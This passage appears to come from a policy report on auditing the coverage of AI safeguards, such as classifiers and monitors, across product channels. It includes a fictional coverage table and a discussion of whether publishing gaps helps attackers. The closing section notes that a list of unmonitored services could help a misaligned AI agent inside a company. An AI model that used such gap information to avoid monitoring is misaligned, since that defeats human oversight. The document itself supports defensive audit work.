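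Auditors also distinguish between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the controls operated effectively". For limited assurance, they do less work, often mostly interviews and analysis, and conclude that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem. Limited assurance would poorly support a claim that a list of channels is complete, because interviews are unlikely to reveal a channel that everyone has forgotten. The Illinois law doesn't specify a level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which American accountants normally use for audits of financial statements, and SOC reports have separate standards.

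Sometimes an auditor can't examine something they agreed to examine, perhaps because the records are missing. If the missing evidence could matter but affects only a limited area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable "except for" that area. If it could undermine the whole conclusion, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. In both cases the auditor reports the missing evidence as a result, as in Jeon's third verdict.

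An auditor who can't test a developer's speech channel might give a qualified opinion. An auditor with no independent records to check the list of channels against should probably disclaim any opinion on total coverage, since the missing channels could be any size. A channel's share of traffic is a bad measure of its importance, because attackers can choose which channel to use.

Few firms can do this work yet. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI researchers to lack auditing experience or independence. It suggests that firms experienced in SOC 2 reports, which cover areas such as security, might develop the expertise by 2028. A large customer can act sooner by asking for a coverage statement before signing a contract. In *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026), the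 audit firm Linford & Company compares AI today with cloud computing in about 2010, when buyers rather than legislators made independent reports a condition of doing business. Linford has a commercial interest in this happening again.

### A coverage statement

The statement below combines lessons from the aerospace, software and AI cases. It does not come from any law or standard, and the company is fictional. The discrimination figures use ordinary harmless test items and count flags instead of blocks for safeguards that only raise flags.

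| Channel | Owner | Layers that reach it | Discrimination | Tested (2026) | Exemption and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App, text | App team | Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 91 points | 9 November | None |
| App, images | App team | Refusal training, image guard, output classifier | 84 points | 9 November | None |
| App, speech | Speech team | Refusal training, classifiers that read a transcript | 80 points, words only | 12 October | Tone and background sounds, because no available guard passed the company's tests. Expires 31 March 2027 |
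| Web pages that agents read | Agents team | Refusal training, classifier on tool results | 86 points | 9 November | None |
| Developer interface, text only | Platform team | Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 88 points | 9 November | None |
| Partner's cloud, text only | Partnerships team | Refusal training, classifiers that the partner runs | Not measured | Never | Live testing, because the contract doesn't allow it yet. Expires 31 January 2027 |
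| Vetted laboratories, text only | Access team | Refusal training, classifiers that flag but don't block | 89 points, flags only | 9 November | Blocking, because false alarms interrupt vaccine research. Expires 30 June 2027 |
| Contractors' rating platform, text only | Training team | Classifiers that flag but don't block | 87 points, flags only | 26 October | Blocking, because contractors have to rate unsafe answers. Expires 30 June 2027 |
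| Evaluations of unreleased models | Research team | Sandbox, monitor that alerts staff | 71 points, alerts only | 2 November | Classifiers, because they would hide what a model can do. Expires when each evaluation ends |

This company could truthfully advertise that a classifier or monitor reaches all nine channels. A reader of the statement would also learn that nobody has measured whether the classifiers on the partner's cloud work. "Not measured" differs from zero, which would mean that the company had tested those classifiers and found them useless.

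The company needs a rule for dividing traffic into rows, because it could otherwise hide a gap by merging two routes into one row. Suppose 95% of the app's requests are text and 5% are images. A combined row, weighted by traffic, would show a discrimination of 91 points. If the image guard then failed completely, the combined figure would fall only to 86, which might pass for normal variation. Two routes should therefore share a row only if the same layers inspect both, with the same settings.

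An auditor also needs more than a guard's discrimination score, because guards with different error rates can have the same score. A guard that blocks 99% of harmful items and 8% of harmless ones scores 91 points, as does one that blocks 92% and 1%, but the second lets through eight times as many harmful items. The auditor needs both block rates, as well as the languages tested and the sources of the test items. The choice of harmless items alone can greatly change the results, as it did for GuardReasoner-VL.

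By the expiry date, each owner has to close the gap, present new evidence for keeping the exemption, or shut the channel. Aviation's coverage rule similarly requires a team to resolve every gap, but it sets no expiry date for deactivated code.

### Checking the list against other records

An auditor who tests every row can find out whether the rows are accurate, but not whether one is missing. Financial auditors treat these as separate tests. To check that recorded sales really happened, they pick entries in the accounts and look for the delivery notes. To check that the accounts are complete, they start with delivery notes and look for the entries. An auditor of safeguards should likewise start from records that the safeguard team doesn't produce:

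- Bills show what customers paid for. A charge for processing video, for example, would reveal a channel that is not in the statement above. Bills leave out free and internal use.
- Network records show which programs connected to the servers that run the model, including internal ones, though often not what they sent.
- Records from the software that assigns computing jobs show training runs and evaluations.
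- Payments to suppliers can reveal people with unusual access. A large invoice from a staffing company might lead the auditor to the contractors' platform.

An auditor who compares only totals can miss gaps in coverage. Suppose a company billed 400 million requests in October and its classifiers' log also has 400 million entries, but a software fault recorded 2 million requests twice. The log then contains only 398 million different requests, and the other 2 million never reached a classifier. The auditor could find them by matching request IDs between the billing records and the log. If 1.9 million of them came from one customer account, the auditor would know to start with that account.

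After finding the channels, the auditor can send harmful and harmless test items through each one and check the results against the statement. In Illinois, it is unclear whether auditors can insist on this. The Act gives them access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but doesn't specify whether this includes billing and network records or permission to test the live system. The developer may also ban copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises. An auditor should settle these questions before taking the job, and should report in the opinion any refusal that prevents an important test.

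Independent records have limits too. The partner's cloud has its own bills and networks, and a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere would not appear in any of the company's records.

### Whether publishing gaps helps attackers

The main objection to coverage statements is that attackers can use them to find gaps. Someone who reads that speech classifiers don't analyze tone, or that a partner's cloud is untested, can skip the work of probing every channel. The same information might help a misaligned model. A list of unmonitored services could be even more useful to an AI agent inside the company than to an outsider, because the agent may already have access to services the outsider can't reach.

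The harm from publishing a gap depends on how easily attackers would find it anyway and how long it stays open. In a hypothetical case, 100 people a month look for a way around a safeguard, and 10 of them would find the gap unaided.

| Policy | People who find the gap each month | Months until it closes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it secret, with no deadline | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Publish it immediately | 100 | 2 | 200 |
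| Tell a regulator in confidence, with a deadline | 10 | 2 | 20 |

In this example, publication would do less harm than secrecy only if it led the company to close the gap within about five weeks. Confidential disclosure with a deadline would do much less harm than either, provided the regulator enforces the deadline. For a gap that almost any attacker would find, such as an app that doesn't check images at all, secrecy achieves little, so users might as well know.

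The EU Code already separates the two audiences. The AI Office receives the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public summary can leave out details whose publication would weaken the safeguards. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. For example, a developer could write that it is withholding two exemptions until it closes them.

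In Illinois, the auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the rest. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have some. Unless officials get them, the auditor, whom the developer pays, may be the only outsider who knows about a serious gap.

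A company can publish useful aggregate figures without revealing a map of its gaps. The fictional company could report that it has nine channels, that five have exemptions, none of which has expired, and that one channel has never been tested. It should also publish the lowest discrimination score, because an average would hide the weakest channel. Companies often share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, and publish a shorter SOC 3 report for everyone else. A hospital that uses the partner's cloud could see the row for that cloud under the same kind of agreement.

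Withholding aggregate figures gives less protection against models. A capable agent may assume that someone is watching it whatever the company publishes, and a high published rate might discourage misbehaviour. The detailed list is more dangerous, so the company should keep it out of training data and any system its agents can read.

Outsiders who discover a gap also need a deadline after which they can publish, because a company that could keep them quiet indefinitely would have less reason to fix the gap. The Code sets such a deadline for the independent evaluators to whom a signatory gives access for monitoring released models. The signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.
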